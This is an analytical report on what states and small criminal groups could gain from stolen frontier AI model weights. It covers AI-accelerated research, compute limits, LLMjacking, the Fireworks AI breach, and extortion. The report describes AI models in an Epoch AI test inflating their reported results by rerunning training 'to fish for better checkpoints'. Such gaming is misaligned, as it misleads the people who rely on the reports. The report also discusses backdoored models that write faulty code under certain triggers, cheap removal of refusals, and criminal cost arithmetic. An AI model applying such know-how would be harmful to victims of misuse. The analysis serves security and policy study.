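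AI 2027 doesn't show how much the stolen weights are worth on their own. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress when DeepCent steals it. DeepCent reaches a tenfold speed-up only after months of further training, while a spy is also supplying OpenBrain's research secrets. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how far behind DeepCent would have been without the theft.

DeepCent is also far larger than the laboratory in this section's example. After the theft, its main site has the equivalent of two million H100s, which can do about twenty times as much arithmetic as the laboratory's 100,000 H200s. China has that much computing in the scenario partly because Huawei is assumed to produce two million chips in about a year, ten times the maximum American officials thought it could make in 2025. A state could approach DeepCent's position only by taking over much of its AI industry, as the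 Chinese government does in the story.

People debating such thefts online disagree about how much the weights would matter. One contributor imagined a leading country that needs four months to build each of its next two generations of AI, the second of which is superintelligent. A rival steals the leader's current model but has only a fifth of the leader's computing power, so it needs 20 months per generation. Without the theft, the rival would have needed 18 months to match the stolen model.

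| | Months until superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Leader | 8 |
| Rival with the stolen model | 40 |
| Rival without it | 58 |

On these figures, the theft saves the rival 18 months but still leaves it 32 months behind. The contributor thought the theft was dangerous anyway, because neither side would know the true figures and the leader might cut back on safety work for fear of losing. Another participant expected computing power to matter more than weights. A third argued that a model good enough to do most AI research would soon find ways to train equally strong models with much less computing power, so the rival's shortage of chips would matter less. This argument depends on how good AI models are at research, on which there is now some evidence.

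### How much AI speeds up AI research in late 2026

Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

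On the main measure, an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

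METR's estimate is close to what Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in *AI 2027*. They attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress, as Agent-2 does in the scenario, doubles the pace overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that progress is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

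METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra research a state laboratory could do with a stolen model. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory's existing models already speed up its research by a factor of 1.3 and a stolen, unreleased model would raise this to 1.7. Over the eight-month lead calculated earlier for such a model, the laboratory would do a little over two months of extra research. If Anthropic's pace were instead 3, METR's high figure, the laboratory would gain about five months. If it were 1.3, the low figure, the laboratory would gain nothing, because the stolen model would be no more help than the models it already had.

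A test by Epoch AI suggests that a laboratory without good researchers would gain much less. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

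Both models also inflated their reported results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

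The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company whose researchers choose the questions, supervise the models and throw out bad results, while Epoch AI tested models working alone on a single problem. A state laboratory with several hundred experienced researchers could use a stolen model much as Anthropic uses its own. A ministry with the chips but without those researchers might spend months pursuing apparent improvements that weren't real.

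### Why scarce chips limit faster research

A good deal of AI research consists of waiting for experiments. Researchers have an idea, write the code, train a model to test the idea and study the result. An AI model can do the writing and analysis faster, but the training run takes as long as before. If the stolen model runs on chips that the laboratory would otherwise use for experiments, the training runs take even longer. A simple formula captures both effects:

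speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on staff work ÷ speed-up of staff work + share of time on experiments ÷ share of chips left for experiments)

Suppose staff work and experiments each take half the time of a typical project, and the laboratory previously used all its chips for experiments.

| Chips running the stolen model | Overall speed-up if staff work is twice as fast | Overall speed-up if staff work is ten times as fast |
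|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Even if the stolen model did all the staff work instantly, research would be at most twice as fast. If the laboratory gave half its chips to the model, research would be slower than before the theft.

At the rate of use assumed earlier for a rival firm, agents for 500 researchers would need about 550 H200s, or 0.6 per cent of the laboratory's chips. The first row is therefore the realistic one if people still direct the research. The lower rows would apply if the laboratory ran very large numbers of autonomous agents. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3. These do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast.

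The laboratory's 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, enough for 800 small tests the size of Epoch AI's. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and large tests take much more computing. Cursor's share of the computing for Composer 2.5, about 12 million H200-hours, would occupy all the chips for five days.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. This is evidence against a hard limit, but Anthropic can buy chips without an export licence. A state laboratory would reach any such limit sooner. It could delay this by having the stolen model write more efficient training code or choose experiments more carefully, though Epoch AI's test results suggest that models are not yet good at choosing experiments.

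### What would hold the state back

The laboratory would have to divide its chips between the stolen model and its own models. If it gave 10 per cent of them to the stolen model, a training run that would otherwise take 90 days would take 100. That delay would be worth accepting for an unreleased model with an eight-month lead, but not for one that open-weight models will match within weeks.

A state would also have to consider whether the developer had planted hidden behaviour in the model. The kind of training that makes a model respond to a secret passphrase might also make it write subtly faulty code when its instructions suggest that it is working for a foreign military. Testers can look for such behaviour but can't prove that it is absent, because they don't know what would trigger it. Running the model on isolated machines would keep it from sending information out but would not protect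 its users from bad advice.

Fear that the stolen model has been tampered with would probably restrict weapons work the most, since a fault in guidance software might not show until a war. It matters less in hacking, where the operators soon learn whether an attack has worked. In research, it adds less work than one might expect, because the laboratory has to check results even from a model that nobody has tampered with.

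Secrecy also has drawbacks. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expects China to cut its main data centre off from outside networks and divide its researchers into closed groups, partly because it fears American sabotage. Closed groups repeat each other's mistakes, and Kristie Macrakis made a similar argument about East Germany's secretive computer research. Secrecy would rule out most industrial uses of the stolen weights, but intelligence services normally work in secret.

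The most serious obstacle may be that the theft works only once. Dean assumes that the American government would discover it within a month and help the company tighten its security. Security that could withstand the most capable states would take about a year to achieve, but a partial fix could come much sooner. In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying the 10-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. The American president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, though they do little damage.

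Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are so much smaller. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of the most important findings with 2 terabytes of weights and puts the ratio at about a million, although it is two billion by those figures. An employee can memorise a kilobyte. In the scenario, China's last spy passes on secrets until August 2027, and after that DeepCent has to train its own models without help.

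Dean's assumption of quick discovery is doubtful, because RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups go unnoticed for years. If the developer noticed nothing, the state could copy each new model as soon as it was finished and keep its lead over open-weight models. Lasting access would then be far more valuable than any single model. The state may therefore gain most over several years by using each model sparingly, since selling it, boasting about it or using it in a spectacular attack might lead the developer to the intruders.

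### States with skilled hackers and few chips

North Korea has capable hackers but probably very few suitable chips. If it obtained 64 H200s through intermediaries, it could run four copies of the example model. If its engineers ran them well, they could make about 300 attempts a day at the kind of attack AISI tested, using 100 million tokens each. At a tenth of that efficiency, they could still make 30 a day, which would be very useful to a hacking unit because the model can take over a whole network.

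But alternatives to the stolen model are more attractive to such a state because they need so little hardware. GLM-5.3 fits on two H200s, so the same 64 chips could hold 32 copies of it. The stolen model would be worth running only against targets that GLM-5.3 couldn't break into, or against targets where each failed attempt risked alerting the defenders.

The stolen model would be close to useless to North Korea for AI research. Training all 2 trillion parameters takes at least 170 H200s for memory alone, so with 64 chips North Korea could run only small fine-tunes. It would also have no large training programme for the model to speed up.

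Russia would gain more than North Korea but less than China. The espionage group that Anthropic described shows that Russian hackers already know how to organise their work around AI agents. Yandex's 3,800 or so A100s can do about as much arithmetic as 1,200 H200s. If the government took them over, it could run a stolen model for its intelligence services and perhaps train it further on Russian material. But these chips provide little more than 1 per cent of the Chinese laboratory's computing power, so Russia would gain much of the benefit in espionage and hardly any in research.

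A state in this position might gain more by trading the weights to China for money, chips or finished results than by using them itself. China would then have to consider that the seller, and not only the developer, might have tampered with the model.

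## What a small criminal group would gain

Ten criminals who copied a frontier model would have the same file as a state laboratory with 100,000 chips. Suppose they can afford to rent one server with eight H200s, and one or two of them have run open-weight models before. They would fit RAND's OC3 level, which allows a budget of up to $1 million. Renting the server for a year at $576 a day would use about a fifth of that maximum.

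### One rented server

The example model barely fits on the server, leaving 14 to 47 GB of memory free. If half of that is used as working space, the rest can hold one to five conversations of 128,000 tokens, a length AI agents can easily reach on a long task. A second server would double the rent but make room for more than a hundred such conversations, because the weights would take up almost none of its memory.

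The group could pay even more if it isn't skilled at serving models. The user who set up Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s within days of its release got 147 tokens a second. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $91 per million tokens, compared with RAND's price of $5. A patient engineer could improve on that, but the group might not have guides for the stolen model like the public ones for Kimi K3.

The group could easily remove the model's refusals with at most a few hundred dollars of computing, but it could not train all the model's parameters, which requires at least 170 H200s. It would therefore have a frontier model that no longer refuses requests, and could run a few tasks at a time, until open-weight models caught up some months later.

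### Access that somebody else pays for

Criminals already have a cheaper way to use frontier models. They steal the keys or login tokens that a company uses to reach a large language model (LLM) through a cloud service, and use the model at the company's expense. Sysdig, the security firm that named this practice LLMjacking, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024.

By 2026, hijacking access to AI models had become an organised trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled that year. Muncaster reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours. Attackers also switched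 on AI services that several victims had never used, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026).

Some groups only steal credentials. Others pool the stolen accounts and sell access to them through gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". Sugue describes one service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs.

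The next table compares what the group of ten could use for a month, at $3 per chip-hour.

| Option | Monthly cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen frontier model on two servers | $34,560 | Removable |
| Stolen frontier model on one server | $17,280 | Removable |
| GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on two H200s | $4,320 | Removable |
| Ten subscriptions to hijacked access | $600 | Still in place |

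Hijacked access can also provide far more output than running stolen weights on one or two servers. A full 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so $100,000 of hijacked usage in a day would cover nearly 1,200 attempts. A skilled team running one attempt at a time on one server would manage about four a day and need almost ten months to match that. Two well-run servers handling many conversations at once could do it in a little over two weeks. However, $100,000 days are among the worst cases Google saw, and a gateway's many customers may share the access from one hijacked account.

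The developer also keeps the model running correctly, and when it releases a better one, anyone with a working key can often switch to it that day. Anthropic says the activity also appears to come from the key's owner, which gives the attackers cover. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

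There seem to be enough exposed AI systems for criminals to automate the search for them. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Techzine attributes the campaign to three connected criminal actors. Because these were attempts on decoys, the figure doesn't show how many real systems the criminals got into. In October 2026 Markovic reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers had built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

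Hijacked access has drawbacks. The developer can still see the requests, refuse them and cancel the key. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected customers to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic credentials. Prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, so the $60 offer may not last. But even at ten times that price, access would cost a small criminal group only about a third as much as renting one server.

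A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models, then attacked about thirty more AI companies in roughly four days. The group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to get that access, and all of them failed. As far as Anthropic reports, the group wanted to use the model rather than own a copy of it.

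### What the Fireworks intruders took

The October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI is the closest public case to a small criminal group stealing model weights. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. A few days later, it said in its first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*).

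On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the company's development machines and ran their own program there. Fireworks updated its bulletin on 9 November to say that intruders had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models belonging to a limited number of customers. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) summarises the bulletin as referring to dataset fragments and the weights of unfinished models.

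| Customer | What the intruders reached | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence data | Uber had found no misuse |
| Cursor | Records of coding agents' work, including credentials | Tampering with a Claude Code extension |
| Notion | AI chat transcripts from under 1 per cent of workspaces | Not known |
| Unnamed customers | Incomplete model weights | Not known |

The Uber and Cursor entries come mainly from David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). The theft from Uber affected at least 7,870 people in three American states, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The Notion figure comes from Arghire's *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

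Headlines overstate how certain it is that a criminal group took the weights. Fireworks says evidence links a well-known, financially motivated group to the first incident, but it did not say who was behind the second. Claims Journal places the incomplete models in the first incident, but *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists only account details, billing information and secrets for the first and puts the datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second.

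It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. The weights could come from a model partway through training, which would run, though perhaps badly, or from a file missing some of its arrays, which would not run until someone replaced them. Fireworks mostly helps companies use open-weight models, so the stolen weights were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. If so, the thieves would gain only what the customer's training had added. That might be a slightly better way of sorting support requests, or something as valuable as Cursor's Composer, whose training ran partly through Fireworks. Cursor's notice, though, concerns records and credentials, not weights.

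In the only clear misuse so far, someone used credentials found among Cursor's stolen records to alter an extension in Cursor's copy of an online marketplace. This fits 杨's account that the group was after access tokens to resell. But the lack of any clear misuse of the weights is weak evidence that they were worthless to the thieves. People harmed by a tampered extension may notice and complain, whereas Fireworks and its customers would see no sign of a model running on the thieves' own server.

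### Holding a model to ransom

Thieves can also make money from a model without running it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers a quarter in which Mandiant worked on several cases of extortion involving stolen AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the attackers took models, prompts, source code and research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one healthcare company lost drug research as well as a proprietary model. Neither outlet names the victims or reports that any paid.

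The group of ten would probably do better to demand a ransom than to use the model. A ransom demand requires no chips or skill in running models, and its size depends on what the developer stands to lose. Before GTG-50020 turned to AI companies, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from the victim or from buyers. The lower sum would cover seven years' rent on an eight-chip server. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might pay much more.

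Criminals in general have been moving towards this kind of extortion. Attackers used to rely on encrypting a victim's files and charging for the key. Unit 42's *Extortion Activity No Longer Requires Encryption for Payment* reports that attackers encrypted files in 78 per cent of its extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90 per cent or more in the previous four years. In the other cases, the threat to publish or sell the data could be enough.

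A developer would still have good reasons to refuse to pay. The group could promise to delete the weights but keep a copy, sell it quietly and ask for more money the next year. If the developer did refuse, the group might publish the weights to make its next threat believable. Thieves leaked material stolen from the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* daily for a week in August 2026, and security researchers recognised a familiar extortion method (Kapko, 2026, *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet*). A group this small seems likely to make more money from ransom than from using the model, but that doesn't necessarily make the rest of the world safer, because extortionists who never meant to run the model may end up releasing it to everyone.

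### Running a model on a victim's machines

A group that wants to run a model may not have to rent a server. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with apparent links to China, ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims would have paid for the computing, and no AI company would have seen the requests. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America since 2023, and stayed in some of their networks for more than a year. Gizmodo quotes Google as saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools".

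The method doesn't depend on state backing, although UNC6508 is not a gang of ten and its attribution is only a suspicion. In April 2026 another attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful GPU machines in a victim's cloud account, and then looked for more capacity. Running the example model on one or two hijacked servers would cost a victim $576 to $1,152 a day at the rental price used here. That is about 1 per cent of the largest daily bills from LLMjacking, so a criminal group could plausibly find accounts that could sustain that spending.

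However, hijacked machines are a poor place to keep stolen weights. The group could lose access to the machines at any moment, and investigators might find the weights and tell the developer. An open-weight model doesn't carry that second risk, because its developer has already released it. Google saw UNC6508 running a model that anyone could download, even though UNC6508 also steals AI research.

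### Crimes that need little computing

A small group can do a lot of harm without a frontier model. *Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper (Puri, January 2026), estimated how much computing it would take to use AI to repeat well-known campaigns of disinformation, personalised phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, including the automated disinformation around Britain's Brexit referendum.

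Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Some details of the past cases were unknown, such as the length of posts or the resolution of images, so Puri ran simulations across a range of values. Ten V100s would provide more computing power than any of the campaigns would need, even by the upper estimates. Someone could buy such a cluster second-hand for thousands of dollars, and a server with eight H200s is several times more powerful.

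The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. Earlier experiments partly support this assumption. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised faked images from a much smaller model only about 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. Puri also found that the model size needed to reach a modest score on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year, though developers may have tuned their models to those tests.

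Puri did not test whether the campaigns would work, and a real one needs fake accounts and a way to collect the money as well as computing. Puri argues that rules aimed at large models leave small ones unregulated. The work also implies that a gang planning any of these crimes could use a free model on cheap hardware and would gain little from stealing weights.

This is the best evidence that small groups gain little, but it covers only campaigns modelled on past cases. That claim is weaker for tasks that free models can't do. For example, a version of Mythos often took over AISI's simulated network, while GLM-5.2 usually stalled. A skilled group running that version of Mythos on one server could make about four attempts a day. A group that got only 16.8 tokens a second, the speed the early user of Kimi K3 got for a single request, could make about one every three days.

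Even the slow group could profit. It would pay about $17,000 a month in rent for about ten attempts, and one ransom of the size GTG-50020 sought would cover several years of rent. AISI's networks had no defenders, so the success rate against real companies would be much lower. The opportunity would also be brief if open-weight models caught up as quickly as GLM-5.3 seems to have done. Still, an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability could be worth millions to ten people with one server.

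A lack of chips would matter least to a small group that wants help with a single catastrophic attack. It would hardly slow the group down, because ten people could afford hundreds of 10-million-token tasks at about $330 each. They would gain only if the stolen model gave help that no free model gives, and they would still need materials and practical skill. A gang that wants money has little reason to attempt such an attack, but a small group with other motives might.

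### Selling or publishing the weights

The group's eight chips don't limit the harm if the group passes the file on. If it sold the file to a state laboratory or a large firm, what happened next would depend on the buyer's chips, engineers and aims.

By the earlier estimate, a firm with 10,000 H200s and an eight-month lead could earn about $340 million by selling access to an unreleased model. If it paid 1 per cent of that for the weights, the criminal group would get $3.4 million, more than GTG-50020 sought for its stolen data. A model already on sale would fetch much less, since most buyers could use or distil it without the weights.

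Sceptics can reply that hardly anyone would buy stolen weights. Only a few organisations have enough chips to make such a price worthwhile, and some of them could steal the weights themselves. A buyer would also have to worry that the seller was a police officer or a fraud, or had altered the model. Existing criminal markets deal in simpler goods. For example, UNC6780, a criminal group that attacks software that developers use to build AI products, sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals. A buyer can check one of these keys in seconds and replace it cheaply if it stops working.

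These obstacles would lower the price and make a sale less likely. They would do much less to limit the harm from a completed sale, because one capable buyer is enough to cause it. The group may not find it hard to prove that the weights are genuine. It could run the model on its one server and let the buyer question it, which is far easier than serving thousands of users.

Publication removes the need to find a buyer. Once copies spread, the model is in effect open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware gains whatever lead it still has over other open-weight models. Under the seven-month lag and April release assumed earlier, that lead would be about five months if the group published an unreleased model five months after stealing it. The group's lack of skill would not hold other users back, because specialists in serving models might have the model running well within days or weeks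 and would probably share their improvements, as they do for other models.

A hacking group that needed only a little more ability could gain more from stolen weights than a leading laboratory with a good model of its own, so the capability of the most capable recipient is only a rough guide to the harm. Publishing the weights also favours people who ignore the law, since an American company that knowingly used them would risk prosecution.

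If stolen weights are published, the developer at least finds out, and can warn likely targets and give defenders early access to the same model. After a secret sale, the developer may not know that it needs to do either.
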